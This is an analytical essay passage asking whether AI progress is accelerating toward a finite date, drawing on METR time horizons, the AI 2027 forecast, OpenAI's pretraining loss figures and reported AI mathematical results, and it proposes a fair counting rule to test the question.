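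Pooling companies can also make releases appear to speed up when no single company is releasing faster. If one company releases a model every 100 days and six others then start doing the same, the average gap falls to about 14 days. *Plotting AI model release cadence* therefore plots five companies separately, to check a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick. He argued in June 2026 that if AI could improve itself even slightly, releases should speed up, and that this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. The plot shows releases speeding up at those two companies but not at Google, Meta or DeepSeek. That fits Mollick's explanation, but larger budgets could have had the same effect.

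Segreto also writes that the gap between releases is halving. The flagship models he counts came an average of 38 days apart in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and about 8 in the first half of 2026. But these gaps are shrinking per year, and a limit date requires them to shrink by a steady ratio per release. If the average gap halves every year, releases grow exponentially. The industry would release a model every minute by about 2040, which is absurd, but the sequence would still have no limit date.

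### How METR measures task length

Tracking a measured quantity avoids the question of what counts as a release. The best-known one for AI is the time horizon from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success on the curve is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

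*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By May, the leading estimate was about 16 hours, for Mythos Preview (Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*).

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at four months. By Lee's figures, each doubling took about 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, 3.7 months between o1 and GPT-5, and 3 months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

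The gaps seem to shrink across those three figures, though the last figure is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. The last doubling time would be about 8 months at 5 hours, which would mean the horizon's growth had slowed, and about six weeks at 66 hours. METR warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with the tasks it had in May.

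The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Errors that affect short and long tasks equally would have this result, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how long a doubling takes. He could not test whether METR's best professionals did the hardest tasks. That bias might matter more, because it would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

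Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI had improved at a constant rate, the horizon would have grown quickly through the easy range and then more slowly. Instead, its growth sped up, which suggests that the acceleration after 2024 was real.

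METR's tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of them useful.

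Horizons also seem shorter in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, whereas the benchmark had shown 12 hours eight months earlier. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI can do inside OpenAI is growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But the success rate doubled in seven months, so the real horizon was probably growing fast from a lower level.

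### If each doubling takes 10% less time

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. One variant of the forecast behind it assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the next ones take 0.9d, 0.81d and so on, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes d/(1 − 0.9) = 10d months. With a first doubling of four months, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

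Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours. After ten doublings, in month 26, it would be about eight working years. After twenty, in month 35, it would be about 8,400 working years. Infinitely many doublings would then have to fit into the last five months. If every doubling took four months instead, ten would take 40 months and twenty would take 80. With shrinking intervals, the horizon follows the same form as von Foerster's population formula, K/τ^k, but with k about 6.6 instead of 0.99.

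Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the usual reason for expecting each doubling of task length to take less time than the last. Once AI has the planning and error-correction skills for tasks that take weeks, it should be able to do tasks that take months. This is plausible, because going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. But longer tasks also tend to involve more decisions about what is worth doing, and METR found models weakest at those.

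In a long 2025 critique of the forecast, the blogger titotal argued that it offered little evidence that the intervals shrink, that its curve fitted the earlier data badly when extended backwards, and that the assumption of shrinking intervals largely determined the answer. The last point follows from the sum of the intervals, which puts the limit date 10d months away whether the horizon starts at one second or one month. The starting horizon, the best-measured number in the model, therefore has no effect on that date.

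Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some corrections but defended the idea that doubling times shrink. He argued that an AI able to do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite. If such an AI will ever exist, the doublings must speed up at some point. This is a sound argument that the horizon could become infinite, but it does not show that doubling times have begun to shrink or that each is 10% shorter than the last, and the forecast date depends on both.

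The data so far cannot settle the matter. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, but most of the recent speed-up has come since then. The table fits two curves to Lee's figures. In the first, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028. In the second, the horizon grows exponentially, with a faster rate after December 2024, and never becomes infinite.

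| Date | METR's estimate | Doublings shrink by 10% | One change of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 (o1) | 40 minutes | 54 minutes | 40 minutes |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| February 2027 | – | about 400 hours | about 140 hours |

Both curves fit well. Even in February 2027 they differ by less than a factor of three, while METR's upper limit for Opus 4.6 was more than five times its best estimate. The limit date also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If each takes 5% less time, the curve still fits roughly, but the horizon becomes infinite in 2032.

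### What an infinite time horizon would mean

An infinite time horizon is possible, unlike an infinite population. Suppose a model makes irreparable mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work. Its 50% horizon is then 0.69 divided by that rate, so an average of one such mistake every 23 hours gives a horizon of about 16 hours. If the rate fell linearly to zero over three years, the horizon would grow in proportion to 1/x, where x is the time remaining, and go to infinity at the end. Nothing else about the model would have to become infinite, or even change quickly.

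An imperfect model could also have an infinite 50% horizon. If it made its fatal mistakes mainly at the beginning of a task, it might fail 40% of the time however long the task was, so its chance of success would never fall below a half.

An infinite horizon would therefore mean that a model could do tasks of any length about as well as people can, at least for the kinds of tasks in the test. That would be a very important change, but it is close to the threshold Kendiukhov calls a weak singularity, and it does not require runaway improvement, since AI could pass it and then improve slowly. METR also could not observe an infinite horizon directly, because nobody can time a person on a task that takes 8,400 years.

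### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

The time horizon measures how finished models perform on tasks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, covers an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. It reports each model's loss, or log-perplexity, on text that was not in its training data. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the latest models have losses below 0.8, or about 2.2 options.

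In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Each fall of 0.01 in the loss can serve as a milestone. These milestones came about 166 days apart before the bend and have come about 23 days apart since. On the fitted lines, the gap shrinks once and then stays the same, so there is no limit date. Two straight lines can't produce one, but fewer than ten months of data after the bend are not enough to support a more complicated curve. The loss also can't fall below zero, and its real floor must be higher because nobody could predict every word of a text. The faster the loss falls, the sooner its fall has to slow down.

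What happens next depends on what caused the bend. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI doing the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed improvements at once. If so, the steep stretch should end when the backlog runs out.

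The flat stretch before the bend supports this explanation. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also mentions a worry that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so later models would look worse than they were, and the factor of seven would be too high.

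A recent speed-up in AI progress has not led to a further one. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, so the new method more than doubled the pace. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in three of four measures.

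METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence of a feedback loop. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and found that its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but the company redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits the data quite well.

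Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, whether there is a limit date depends on when the pace doubles again. There is a limit date if the pace doubles with every further unit of progress, because the time per unit keeps halving, but not if it doubles once every calendar year. A single doubling is consistent with either pattern, and with no further doubling.

### Whether the results of November 2026 are bunching

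Bauschard, who suggested that the singularity's beginning might look like six days in late November, argues from a longer run of results. In August, Claude improved a bound on how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where they all would if the Riemann hypothesis is true. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In October, it proved a much better limit on how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Bauschard calls the three months between the partial result and the full proof "the real headline".

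Two results have only one gap between them, so they can't show that gaps are shrinking. Bauschard also chose his six days after they had happened, and anyone who looks for a crowded week in a busy year will find one. His list mixes items of very different importance, such as the name of an artist from 1808 and the Riemann hypothesis. Competition also causes some of the crowding. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of the same conjecture five hours apart, so their two announcements added only one new result.

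Still, the pace in mathematics has clearly risen. The seven Millennium Prize problems, announced in 2000, include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians solved one of the seven in the first 26 years, and AI then solved two within three months. At the old rate, the chance of two or more solutions in any given three months was about one in 20,000.

Results can arrive faster even if AI improves at a steady pace. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another when a model's loss reached about 0.76. Many open problems may be similarly difficult for AI. If so, steady progress would solve them in a burst that would end when only much harder ones remained.

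Bauschard answers that some of the new knowledge helps to build better AI, which would keep the burst going. His best example is the October result, because AI systems spend most of their time multiplying such tables. But a limit of this kind describes how the work grows for enormous tables, and a method that is faster there can be slower at the sizes AI chips handle. The Riemann hypothesis has even less to do with building AI. So although the proofs are good evidence of what the models can do, they are much weaker evidence that the models' results help to build better AI.

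### A counting rule that could test it

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tries to count results by rules that don't depend on what looks impressive afterwards. It tracks several lists of open problems and records of measured progress, and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. By August, people were reporting security flaws in software much faster than in 2025. The count for curl, a widely used program, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 in the first half of 2026. The evidence from mathematics was weaker, and seven measures of improvement in algorithms showed no clear acceleration.

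One of those seven has since changed sharply. The best proven exponent for matrix multiplication (multiplying tables of numbers) fell by only 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024, in six steps. OpenAI's proof in October lowered it from about 2.37 to 2.25, about fifty times the total drop from those six steps. Nobody chose this measure because of the result, so it is better evidence than an item on a list written in November.

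The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems shows how such a count works. Between 2019 and 2025, people solved 13 of them, or just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, people and AI solved two more and half of another. Even if we count these as three, the old rate would produce at least three in a period that long about 11% of the time, so by August this list alone did not show that progress had sped up.

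A fair test of whether milestones are bunching towards a date could use these rules:

1. Use only problems from lists that mathematicians published before 2026, and count a problem once even if it is on several lists.
2. Date each solution to the day of the first complete and correct proof, and ignore partial results and rival proofs.
3. Every three months, divide the number of problems solved by the number still open, because any finite list eventually runs out.
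4. Before counting, write down what each hypothesis predicts for that share. It stays level after a single change of pace, grows by a constant factor if the pace is exponential, and grows by larger and larger factors if there is a limit date.

The third rule is needed because a list of 100 problems can't contain infinitely many milestones. Without it, the count would fall as the list emptied, even if AI were solving the remaining problems faster than ever. Even with these rules, the count could be biased, because companies may aim their models at famous lists, which would speed up progress there more than in the rest of mathematics. The size of that effect could be measured with a second count, using problems that mathematicians chose in advance and kept secret from the companies until the test.

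Suppose the limit date is the start of 2028 and the list of problems is long enough not to run out. The numbers solved in the first three quarters of 2027 might then be 6, 8 and 14, while exponential growth that began the same way would give 6, 8 and 11. Chance alone could easily cause a difference of three, so the test could not separate the two until the last quarter, when the exponential forecast is about 16 and the other is infinite.
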